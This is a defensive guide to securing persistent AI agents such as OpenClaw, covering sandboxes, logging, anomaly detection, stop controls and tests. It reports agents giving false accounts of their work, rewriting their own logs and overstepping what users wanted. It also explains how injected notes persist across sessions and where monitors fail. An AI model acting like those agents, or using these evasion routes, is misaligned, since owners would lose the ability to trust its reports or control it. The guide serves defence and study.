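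Hostile text can also survive in saved conversations. Li and colleagues added a forged record to the saved session of each of three coding agents and then resumed the session. All three agents loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of their runs. The agents ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked the format but not who had written the record.

Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit, because an attacker first needs permission to change the user's files. But a hijacked shell command often has that permission, so it could leave a note with a forged order from the owner for the agent to find after the next restart. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the saved session can contain a copy. The damage is somewhat limited because none of the three agents restored the old session's permission mode. A scheduled task did survive in Claude Code, although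 it didn't run in the test's non-interactive mode.

An attacker could also make lasting changes to OpenClaw's settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool that agents use to change the gateway's configuration. The developers maintained the tool's list of forbidden settings by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings to OpenClaw. A hijacked model could change how the gateway ran commands, used its proxy or forwarded credentials, and the changes could survive a restart.

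The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by replacing the list with an allowlist. The tool now lets the agent change only a few settings, such as those for its prompts and model. The advisory doesn't mention repairing changes made before the update, so owners who ran an older version should check their configuration. The fix covers only this tool, not shell commands that can write to the configuration file.

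Queued work can also lose its restrictions. OSV's *GHSA-82rm-qcfx-2v78* (2026), an advisory later withdrawn as a duplicate, reports that in OpenClaw versions 2026.4.10 to 2026.4.13, queued images and other media could bypass a group chat's tool rules after a restart. OpenClaw now checks queued requests against the sender's current permissions before running them.

### How to avoid sending the same email twice

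Suppose the gateway sends "Paid on 3 March" to the supplier and crashes before recording that it did. When it restarts, OpenClaw tells the model to check the state of any unfinished work before repeating it. This is only an instruction in the prompt, and OpenClaw warns that "effects are not guaranteed exactly once".

Hermes is more cautious and recovers only queued requests that it had not yet started, according to Nous Research's *gateway internals*. If a crash interrupts a request, Hermes marks its outcome as unknown and pauses the requests behind it. The owner may later find the queue stalled, but Hermes is less likely to carry out a request twice. A July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes a compromise in which OpenClaw resumed most interrupted work but asked the user to resend any request it couldn't safely continue.

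Hermes's rule is better for an agent that sends email or makes payments, because a late action usually does less harm than a repeated one. The mail broker can avoid most of the delays by recording each action in these steps:

1. Before sending, it saves a record with a unique key, such as "reply to message 8841", and marks it "pending".
2. When the mail server accepts the email, the broker changes the mark to "sent".
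3. It refuses any later request with the same key.
4. If it finds a pending record after a crash, it searches the sent folder, as described earlier. If the reply isn't there, it asks the owner before sending anything.

The key must come from the incoming message, because the model may word its second reply differently. A scheduled email needs a key too, such as "morning summary, 3 March", because a scheduler may run a missed job again after a restart.

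Databases use a similar technique called write-ahead logging, which Li and colleagues propose for agents. It can help undo a change to a file, but nobody can take back an email that has arrived.

### A clean start

After an ordinary crash, the agent can usually carry on where it left off. After a suspected attack, the owner should start a new session and restore the configuration, instructions and notes from before the incident. The latest backup may already contain text an attacker planted, so it's worth keeping several older copies where the agent can't change them.

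A check at every start can catch some changes. The ExecStartPre setting in systemd runs a script before the agent starts. The script can compare the configuration and instruction files with approved copies and block the start if they differ. The owner has to update the approved copies after each deliberate change.

The instruction files should also be read-only while the agent runs. Ordinary file permissions may not be enough, because an agent that can write to a folder can usually delete a protected file there and create a new one with the same name. For a system service, the ReadOnlyPaths setting prevents this. The agent still needs to write to its notes, so hostile text can survive there.

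Going back to an older version of the program may not end a crash loop. A user on the hosting company Zeabur's forum reported that an OpenClaw container kept crashing after an update to version 2026.4.24, even when they went back to 2026.4.23. The user never found the cause, which could have been a leftover setting or something unrelated. After a failed update, OpenClaw automatically restores the previous version only if the configuration and database format haven't changed, so owners should back up the agent's data along with the program.

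The owner should also look for scheduled jobs that the agent created, which may be in OpenClaw's scheduler, the account's crontab (its list of timed commands) or systemd's timers. Li and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for permission again before it restores any schedule.

### A stop that lasts

An owner who kills a runaway gateway by hand may see it return five seconds later, because "Restart=always" restarts it after any exit, including a kill. The command "systemctl stop" keeps it off, but usually only until the next boot. On a Mac, "openclaw gateway stop" also lasts only for the current boot session, according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*. Adding "--disable" keeps the gateway off until someone explicitly starts it.

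Even after a lasting stop, the task that caused the trouble may resume at the next start. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about this. *Restart recovery* describes a resume after a stop as well as after a restart, while *Manage the Gateway service* states that an ordinary stop doesn't schedule a resume. An owner can cancel the stopped work by setting the variable OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_RESTART_RESUME_SCOPE to a label of their choice, then changing the label before the next start. OpenClaw saves the label with each task and resumes only tasks whose label matches the current one.

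On Linux, a stop file can keep the agent off until a person removes it. The owner adds "ConditionPathExists=!/etc/agent-stopped" to the [Unit] section, and systemd then does not start the agent while that file exists, even after a reboot. Creating the file doesn't stop a running agent, so the owner also has to run "systemctl stop".

The agent must not be able to delete the file or edit the service's settings, which is another reason to run it as a system service under its own account. Any other script that can start the agent should check for the same file first, or it may undo the stop.

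## What can anomaly detection catch, and what should happen after an alarm?

An owner can stop a misbehaving agent only after noticing the misbehaviour, and the agent's own reports are unreliable. Ash, for example, reported that a secret was gone while its owner could still read the email containing it on ProtonMail's server.

The evidence in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) is more systematic. Researchers put agents in projects where a planted file could run in place of a genuine program library. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agent expressed some awareness of a risk during 46 of these, but mentioned the security problem in its final report in only 13. One agent wrote that the file had never run, although independent logs showed it had run 19 times.

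### A log that the agent can't edit

A harness usually saves a transcript of each session. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when permission checks were off. Gemini CLI's attempt failed only because a filter rejected the form of the shell command. Nothing protected the transcript itself, so a differently written command might have worked.

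Li and colleagues call for an append-only log outside the agent, where programs can add entries but not change or delete them. They also want each entry to identify the input that led to the logged action, so an investigator can trace a harmful command back to a particular email.

The simplest way to protect the log is to send each entry immediately to a second machine, or to a user account that the agent can't access. A hijacked agent might still add false entries, but it can't remove earlier ones. If it has administrator rights, it can also switch off logging on its own machine, so a gap in the log should raise an alarm.

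| What to record | Where to collect it | A possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and their child processes | The kernel that runs them | A mail script starts a program it has never used |
| Network destinations and refusals | The network proxy | Repeated refusals for unfamiliar hosts |
| Messages, recipients and attachments | The mail broker | An attachment for a new recipient |
| Changed files | The kernel, or a comparison with saved copies | A new line in the agent's instruction file |
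| Tokens spent | The proxy for model calls | Heavy use at night with no incoming mail |
| Starts, stops and crashes | The supervisor | Several restarts within an hour |

On Linux, the standard audit service can record commands and file changes. Another option is eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that uses eBPF to observe an agent's system calls and the content of its encrypted traffic, with little slowdown.

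A kernel can only record the system calls it receives. If the agent's commands run in a microVM, a recorder on the host won't record them individually. The owner then needs a second recorder inside the microVM or must rely on the proxy and broker logs.

### Thresholds, history and a second model

A fixed threshold raises an alarm when a count reaches a number the owner chose. If an agent may send up to 30 emails a day, the broker could alert the owner at 15. The alarm doesn't block anything, so its threshold can be well below the hard limit. Thresholds work from the first day, but the owner has to guess a sensible number.

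The owner can replace that guess with a measurement by comparing the agent with its own history. Suppose the agent has averaged five emails a day for a month. If it sent each email independently of the others, the daily count would follow a Poisson distribution and reach 12 on about 0.5% of days, so an alarm set at 12 would go off by chance about twice a year. Real email comes in bursts, for instance when suppliers send invoices at the end of the month, so false alarms would be more frequent. The owner can estimate how frequent by running the rule on old logs.

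Comparing an agent's actions with its history also reveals new behavior, such as emailing a new address or contacting a new host. This can justify an alarm even when every count is normal. The history should come from a period without an attack, because otherwise the attack would be treated as normal behavior.

A second model can check whether an action fits the task. Suppose the owner asked for a summary of today's mail, and the agent then attached a bank statement to a message for a stranger. The second model could flag the mismatch even if the agent had sent only one email that day.

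Reviewing models make mistakes too. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an alert for seven successful logins to one mail account within three minutes. One model classified the logins as an attack with 95% confidence because they were too close together for a person to have made them. A second model, assigned to challenge the first, noted that they all came from one internal address with no failed attempts, which is consistent with a mail program reconnecting. A third model, acting as judge, correctly overturned the first verdict, as the logins were harmless.

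Measurements so far favour language models over simpler detectors. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a test on security logs from individual computers, the anomaly detector in the log-analysis program OpenSearch caught 13 of 51 anomalies and raised no false alarms in 24 normal cases. The small language model Llama 3.1 8B caught 45 and raised two false alarms. But two in 24 is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of anywhere from about 2% to 26%, so the test doesn't show whether the rate would be low enough for an owner to tolerate.

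*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 216 runs of coding agents, half of which contained a harmful step. A set of 847 text patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. The language model GPT-4.1-mini caught 95% of the harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. Language models generated the runs, which are tidier than real logs, so both detectors might do worse in practice.

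Detectors also need access to the text the agent reads and writes. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. Detectors given little more than tool names and response lengths scored about 0.64, while those given the text scored at least 0.89.

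The attacked sessions in this test all came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found and removed another source of inflated scores. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the detector without access to the text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64. An owner should distrust a detector's advertised accuracy unless its developers tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

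Logging all this text would create a second copy of the owner's private mail. Instead, the broker can pass each outgoing message to the reviewing model before sending it, then log only the verdict, recipient, subject and attachment names.

### Slow leaks

Suppose a hijacked agent forwards one confidential email a day to a stranger, raising its average from five emails a day to six. Under the same Poisson assumption, the agent would send six or more on 38% of ordinary days, so lowering the daily threshold would mostly add false alarms. Over a month, the expected total rises from 150 to 180. An ordinary month would reach 180 only about 1% of the time, so a monthly check might catch the leak, but only after 30 confidential emails had been sent.

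Other properties make a slow leak much easier to see. An alarm for new recipients would go off on the first email, unless the attacker used an address the agent already wrote to. The age of a process is also a useful sign. Ash's endless scripts used too few resources to reach a sensible threshold, but a daily list of background processes older than 24 hours would have included them. The same list should show scheduled jobs without an end date, such as the one Flux created.

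### A hundred false alarms for one true one

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, of which one is harmful, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The detector raises about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it always catches the harmful action, only about one alarm in 101 is true.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one a day.

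Results can therefore look much better in tests than in everyday use. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs are harmful, 60% of the model's alerts are correct, compared with 9% for the text patterns. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 500 of the model's alerts would be correct.

Anthropic reduces false alarms in Claude Code by running a slower second check on actions that a quick first check flags. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the two checks together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

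A company can employ people to investigate alarms, but most owners of a personal agent have no security team. Checking 100 false alarms a day, at one minute each, would take an hour and 40 minutes. The owner would probably soon stop reading them closely, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts, and could easily dismiss the true one.

It is better to send phone alerts only for a few serious kinds of action, such as sending email, so that the agent's thousands of file reads don't add to the alarms. If the agent sends five emails a day, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of them causes a false alarm about once every 20 days. Any theft through the agent's mail connection has to involve an outgoing email, so the rule will check it. The rule doesn't cover commands that delete local files, so those need their own rule.

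Less serious anomalies can go into a weekly summary, with one entry per task instead of one per action. The summary should show which messages came from people and which from agents. Without that information, an owner in the study by Shapira and colleagues mistook a prompted conversation for a runaway loop.

### Can behaviour alone identify an agent?

Companies also need to find agents that employees installed without permission. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a detector can't identify these agents from the structure of processes and connections alone. An agent typically keeps an encrypted connection to a server and runs shell commands, but npm does the same when it installs a package.

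Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but contact different services, only one of which provides a language model. A detector that relies only on behaviour cannot tell them apart, so it will either flag the harmless program or miss the agent.

Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins of agents. They repeated the test five times. One rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among the processes it had started. It caught nine agents. A broader rule, which applied the same criteria to any program, caught ten. Both rules also flagged all three twins and the npm installation, so 69% of the first rule's alarms and 71% of the second's were correct.

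Canale and Soulis's own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a process contacts. It caught each of the 12 agents in most of the five runs and flagged none of the harmless programs. The test favored the program, because they had corrected it after earlier runs on the same test bench and scanned each agent within seconds of its start. Even so, it caught two of the agents in only three runs.

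Agent Detector also missed some connections because of timing. When an agent connected only now and then, the program detected it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. Some providers share their network addresses with unrelated websites, so the program could identify a lasting connection to them for five minutes at most, while Windows still stored the name associated with the address. The program could not detect an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on Windows. The scans were quick, at about 154 milliseconds each.

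The argument applies only partly to an agent the owner already knows, because the owner doesn't have to work out which process is the agent and can compare its behavior with its history. Canale and Soulis also accept that finer measurements, such as the timing of a model's replies, might separate some agents from ordinary software.

But a hijacked agent can also leave the same log entries as a healthy one. If the log shows only the program, the mail server and the size of the message, sending a bank statement to the owner's accountant looks the same as sending it to a thief. Telling them apart requires knowing the recipient and what the owner asked for. Zavrak's low score for detectors that couldn't read the text supports this. Alarms should therefore depend on names, such as those of recipients, hosts and files, as well as on counts. The missed connections are also a good reason to log continuously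 instead of checking once an hour.

### How OpenAI investigates an alert

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses logs to find out why an agent did something unusual. Ordinary security software can report that a process started or a file changed, but it doesn't record what the user asked for. Codex can export a log of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network requests that its proxy allowed or refused. The log uses OpenTelemetry, a common format that other monitoring software can read.

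When the security software flags something Codex did, an AI triage agent reads the matching log, starting with the original request. It helps separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need escalation, and the security team reviews its analysis. OpenAI's description shows a workable arrangement but gives no figures for how often the triage agent is right.

An owner without a security team could have a second model write a short explanation of each alert. This can save time, but the model shouldn't be able to cancel a serious alarm, because the log it reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic limits this risk by showing its reviewing model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive, and the agent's own explanations, which could sway the reviewer toward a bad decision.

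The verdicts also need protection. Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI's reviewing model stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to, so an owner should keep verdicts in the separate log. OpenAI's example turns on log export in Codex's ordinary settings file, which the owner should make read-only for the agent.

### From a notification to a full stop

An alarm can trigger a mild or a drastic response, depending on how likely and how serious the problem is.

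| Response | How to do it | When to use it | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Message the owner's phone | Any serious anomaly | Anything, until the owner reacts |
| Slow down | Hold outgoing mail and deletions in the broker, and limit model calls to one a minute | Unusual counts, or an attachment for a new recipient | Local damage, and leaks through other services |
| Cut the network | Block all traffic except the log | Signs that data is leaving | Local damage, and use of stolen keys elsewhere |
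| Revoke credentials | Withdraw the agent's access in the mail and model accounts, from another device | Signs that someone has stolen a key | Misuse of data that has already left |
| Stop | Kill the agent's whole control group and block restarts | Continuing damage, or a problem the owner can't explain | Use of stolen keys, and jobs on other machines |

A notification alone is too slow to stop an unattended agent. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose the time needed to contain an attack as one measure of security. If the owner is asleep, containment could easily take eight hours. An agent limited to 10 messages an hour and 30 a day could send all 30 in that time. If the alarm also makes the broker hold outgoing mail, the agent sends nothing more until morning.

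Responses that the owner can easily undo are the best to automate. A false alarm then delays a few emails but doesn't destroy any work. An attacker who knows the rules could set off alarms on purpose, for instance by sending strange emails. If any alarm stopped the agent automatically, the attacker could switch it off at will. A full stop should therefore require stronger evidence, such as continuing deletions or several different alarms at once.

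Claude Code uses a graded response of this kind. When its automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user what to do. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, since the agent usually only has to try again.

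Felicia and colleagues found that, in 89% of the harmful runs the model caught, it raised its alarm at the first harmful step or within the next three. The text patterns were that early in only 23% of the harmful runs they caught, about what random timing would produce. A delay of three steps may be acceptable if the agent is copying files one at a time, but it is too late to stop a single email. The broker should therefore hold any message that triggers an alarm until the owner has checked it.

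Cutting off a machine's network access can also disable its monitoring. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a test of automated defenders on a practice network, the first version of the blocking action cut a machine off from the rest of the network. This also blocked the machine's security alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. An owner's emergency firewall rule should leave open only a connection to the log server, which should accept only new entries.

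If the owner suspects that someone has stolen a key, they should revoke it before investigating, because the attacker may be using it from another computer. The owner can then freeze the agent's processes and copy the log, the workspace and the list of running programs before killing any processes. Restarting first could overwrite evidence of how the attack began.

The monitor can fail too, and the owner can't tell from a lack of alarms whether it is still working. It should therefore send a short message every morning with the number of log entries from the past day. If the message doesn't arrive, or the number is zero, the owner should check the monitor before letting the agent run overnight again.

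## Which controls should an operator install first, and how can each be tested?

Setting up every control described so far could take days, and an agent with a shell and a mailbox is at risk from its first hour. Published advice is consistent about the most important controls, but most of it covers coding agents or large organisations, so the owner of a single assistant has to adapt it.

### Where the published recommendations agree

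NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls three controls mandatory: filtering outgoing traffic, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files. It only recommends the rest of its list, which includes a separate kernel, keys that stay outside the sandbox, and blocking reads outside the workspace.

This ranking suits a coding agent, because an attacker gains little from a hijacked command that can read a private file but can't send anything out. An agent with a mailbox can always send data out, so limits on what it can read matter as much as limits on what it can write. The team also excludes harm from inaccurate model output, which it treats as the user's responsibility, so its list would not have protected Summer Yue's inbox.

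The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, also asks for a sandbox enforced by the operating system and for control of outgoing traffic. It adds alerts for refused actions, logs that reveal tampering, and a test of the sandbox before any agent runs. It also distinguishes containment from authority, using the example of a personal agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, so no sandbox would have stopped it. A sandbox would not stop an agent from misusing its own mailbox either.

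OpenClaw publishes two strict set-ups. The shorter one, called a hardened baseline, keeps the gateway on the local machine, requires a login token, and turns off the shell, the file tools and automation. In the longer one, for organisations, OpenClaw keeps the shell but recommends a sandbox for every session, a workspace that is usually read-only, protected keys, exported logs and a scheduled security audit. OpenAI describes a similar combination for its own persistent agents, with trusted control services, Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions, agent identities and monitoring.

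Governments give the strictest advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out connecting an agent to anyone's main inbox. NIST, the US standards agency, plans more detailed guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes lists of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the downloadable outline covers predictive AI.

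Several of these organizations have products to promote. NVIDIA makes OpenShell, OpenAI sells Codex, and CoSAI, whose founding members include NVIDIA, recommends OpenShell by name. The OpenClaw Foundation sells nothing, but its partners include NVIDIA and OpenAI. The organizations' agreement on sandboxes and traffic filtering is still credible, because an owner can get both from free software that none of them makes.

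The lists from NVIDIA, CoSAI and OpenClaw don't include caps on outgoing email, memory or restarts. Their place in the order below is therefore a judgement based on the harm these caps prevent, the effort they take, and the usefulness the owner loses.

### An order for one person with one machine

The first step is to remove whatever the agent doesn't need. If it only sorts mail, the owner can turn off the shell in a minute, which makes much of the later work unnecessary. The table is for an agent that needs a shell, and the times in it are rough estimates for someone comfortable with a command line.

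| Order | Control | Harm it prevents | Effort | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbox for every session, with no network and no access to the real instruction files | Theft or deletion of private files, and lasting changes to the agent's instructions | 30 minutes | Commands can't see private folders or download software |
| 2 | Separate mailbox with a recipient allowlist | Theft of old mail, and theft by email | An hour with Google Workspace, a day or more for a broker | The agent can't search old mail or write to new contacts |
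| 3 | Prepaid model credit, with automatic top-ups off | An unlimited bill | 5 minutes | The agent stops when the credit runs out |
| 4 | Caps on memory, processes and running time | A frozen machine and endless jobs | 20 minutes | Some long jobs end early |
| 5 | Restart limit and a stop that lasts | Crash loops, and an agent that comes back after its owner stops it | 20 minutes | The agent may stay off after a long network failure |
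| 6 | Alarms for a few serious actions | Slow leaks, and failures of the other controls | Several hours | Time spent on false alarms |
| 7 | Network proxy with an allowlist | Leaks and hostile downloads, once commands need the network | Half a day | Time spent keeping the list up to date |

The sandbox comes first because the other controls depend on it. Without one, a hijacked command can steal the mail password, raise its own memory limit or rewrite the logs. Mailbox controls come next because email access is the largest gap the sandbox leaves open. An owner with neither Workspace nor a broker can give the agent read-only access to its mailbox and send the replies by hand.

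The spending cap is third because it protects only money, but it takes so little time to set up that there is no reason to put it off. Limits on runaway processes and crash loops can wait a few days because the damage is usually temporary. Alarms come later because a single owner may be asleep when they go off.

The network proxy can come last, even though NVIDIA makes traffic filtering mandatory, because commands in OpenClaw's default container have no network access to filter. If the owner wants commands to reach the network, they have to install the proxy before allowing it. OpenClaw's web tools can work from outside the container, so they should also stay off until the proxy is installed.

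### An order for an organisation with many agents

An organisation should start with a register of its agents, each with a named owner, its own identity and its own restricted mail account. Otherwise, staff can't withdraw one agent's access without disrupting others. CoSAI recommends short-lived credentials for each task. It cites a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, where a permanent database password and a reusable network key worsened the damage.

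The next step is a standard configuration that turns on the sandbox, the resource caps and the restart limit together. Each new agent then gets these controls with almost no extra work. Employees should not be able to loosen this configuration, and NVIDIA recommends the same for company-wide lists of forbidden files and connections.

The network proxy moves up to third, because many of the agents will need the network and one proxy can serve them all. Central logging is fourth, and is more useful here than for a single owner because a security team can respond to alarms. Logs also help with the roll-out. OpenAI uses its logs to track how often its network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, which shows where the settings need tuning.

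Agents should get access to more sensitive work only after that, one task at a time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a purchasing agent whose permissions nobody reviews after the first day. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to that agent can change contracts and approve payments. Reviewing permissions every few months would let staff remove those the agent no longer needs.

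Some risks are outside an operator's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents that share rules with other organisations' agents, and agents in open environments with no common authority. An operator can sandbox its own agents, but not a supplier's agent that emails them.

### Why a setting may not be in force

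In OpenClaw, one group of settings describes the container, and a separate setting, the sandbox mode, determines whether commands run in it. An owner can configure a container with no network and a read-only disk but leave the sandbox mode off, in which case every command runs on the host. The configuration file looks secure, and no failure alerts the owner to the mistake.

OpenClaw's audit command, "openclaw security audit", checks for this mismatch and several similar ones. An agent's own settings may override a strict general profile. A list of denied commands for paired devices matches only exact command names, so an entry meant to catch text inside a shell command has no effect. A container also keeps the mounts it started with, so a stricter setting may not apply until the owner deletes the old container.

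The audit's automatic repair is deliberately narrow. It tightens file permissions and access to group chats, for example, but doesn't turn on the sandbox. The owner can set the location for commands to "sandbox" instead of leaving it on "auto", so that commands fail rather than run on the host if someone later turns the sandbox off.

### A harmless test for each control

An audit mostly reads settings, so the owner also has to try the forbidden actions. Each test should be harmless even if the control fails. The owner should ask the agent to perform the action with its own tools, because a command typed into an ordinary terminal doesn't pass through the agent's sandbox. If the model declines, the control hasn't been tested.

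The tests below assume the settings suggested in earlier sections and an owner named Anna.

| Control | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Have the agent run "touch /home/anna/sandbox-test" | An error, and no new file in Anna's home folder |
| Protected instructions | Have the agent add the word "test" to its instruction file | The real file, opened outside the sandbox, is unchanged |
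| Network filter | Have the agent run "curl --noproxy '*' --max-time 10 https://example.com" | No connection |
| Memory cap | Lower the cap to 500 MB, then have the agent run "python3 -c 'bytearray(10**9)'" | The kernel kills the command (exit code 137), and the gateway keeps running |
| Stopping a job | Have the agent start "sleep 3217" in the background, then stop it | "pgrep -af 'sleep 3217'" on the host finds nothing |
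| Recipient allowlist | Have the agent email a second address of Anna's that isn't on the list | A refusal or a returned message, and nothing arrives |
| Spending cap | Buy the smallest amount of credit and let it run out | Model calls fail, and the provider doesn't charge Anna's card |
| Restart limit | Restart the idle agent, then kill it with SIGKILL after each of its eight starts | The waits grow, the agent stays off, and Anna's phone gets a message |
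| Alarm | Have the agent send a harmless attachment to a listed address it has never written to | A message on Anna's phone that doesn't come through the agent |

The agent's report alone is not enough to pass a test. In the instruction-file test, for instance, the agent may truthfully report success because it changed a temporary copy inside the container.

An error can also come from something other than the control being tested. If the network test returns "command not found", the container lacks curl and the filter hasn't been tested. The owner should therefore pair each action that should be refused with a similar one that should succeed, such as writing a file inside the workspace or emailing a listed address. If the setup uses a proxy, the owner should also run the network test without "--noproxy" and check that the proxy's log records a refusal.

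The memory test uses a lowered cap so that a failure briefly takes up only 1 GB of memory. Afterwards, the owner has to restore the normal cap and check its value. On a Mac, Docker's processes run inside a virtual machine, so Anna would have to look for the "sleep" job with "docker top" instead of on the host.

The restart test takes about 21 minutes with the increasing delays recommended earlier. The test uses SIGKILL because systemd treats an ordinary termination signal as a normal exit. If the gateway keeps restarting after five seconds, OpenClaw's original restart settings are still in effect. After a successful test, the owner has to clear the failure with "systemctl reset-failed" before starting the agent again.

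The owner should repeat the quick tests after every update or settings change. CoSAI recommends automatically checking the sandbox's file and network limits before every run, which is practical for an organisation that starts agents from a standard configuration.

### Who should secure the defaults?

OpenClaw's developers leave most of this work to the owner. Their current security guide calls the defaults conservative, and OpenClaw tells people who keep them that "you are in good shape". The defaults restrict who can contact the agent, but the developers also say that hardening requires deliberate configuration.

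Zheng and colleagues think OpenClaw provides too little protection for the access it gets. They cite a test by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw's default defences succeeded in an average of only 17% of 47 attack scenarios. Their remedy still leaves owners to secure their own installations, with the help of a guide for people without technical training and a tool, Aegis4All, that scans an installation and suggests repairs.

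In the study, ten people with no programming background used the tool. All ten completed the scan and fixed something, but only six made all the repairs. Those six were among the seven who reported a basic understanding of the instructions; the other three found them confusing. The sample was very small and there was no comparison group, but the result suggests that written instructions alone would leave many installations partly unprotected.

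A higher score doesn't guarantee that the important controls are on. In the researchers' own Linux trial, the score rose from 58 to 76 out of 100 after repairs to access rules and logging. The first scan had found the sandbox off, but the researchers don't list it among the repairs. The agent refused to move itself to a separate user account because that would have shut down its gateway.

The main argument against strict defaults is that people turn them off. Before OpenAI added automatic review to Codex, users had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access with little oversight (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). An assistant that can't open its owner's documents would tempt many people to disable the sandbox.

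Owners should be able to grant access easily, one folder at a time, but the agent should not start with access to everything. Developers can choose a sandbox, a memory cap and a restart limit without knowing the owner, so the software should turn these on by default. Only the owner knows which folders, recipients and monthly costs are acceptable. The installer could ask about those when someone connects a mailbox, and block the agent from sending mail until the owner answers.

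### Ready-made controls

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines several of these controls, and the NemoClaw package applies them to OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the package enforces its file and network rules on every action the agent takes. CoSAI also values OpenShell's control over model requests, because models in one test got around network restrictions by having the model provider's service fetch web pages for them.

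OpenClaw Enterprise is a separate platform for organisations with many agents. According to Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, OpenAI started the project and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have helped develop it. It combines sandboxes with reviews by language models, detailed permissions, and firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. It is free, and organisations run it on their own machines. When it was announced on 29 September 2026, it had not reached version 1.0, and Lin considered it ready for internal pilots.

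There is little independent evidence that either product works well. Lin reports pilots at Red Hat and OpenAI, but both companies helped build the platform. The one user he quotes praises how fast the agent fixes bugs, not how well the platform contains it. CoSAI calls OpenShell and a similar tool, nono, a practical baseline for people who run agents on their own machines, but gives no test results for either.

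An owner who chooses one of these products should therefore run the same tests on it. The network test is especially important with OpenShell, because by default it only logs violations of its method and path rules. For that test, Anna should have the agent send a forbidden request to a listed host, such as a POST where the policy allows only GET, and check that the proxy refuses it.
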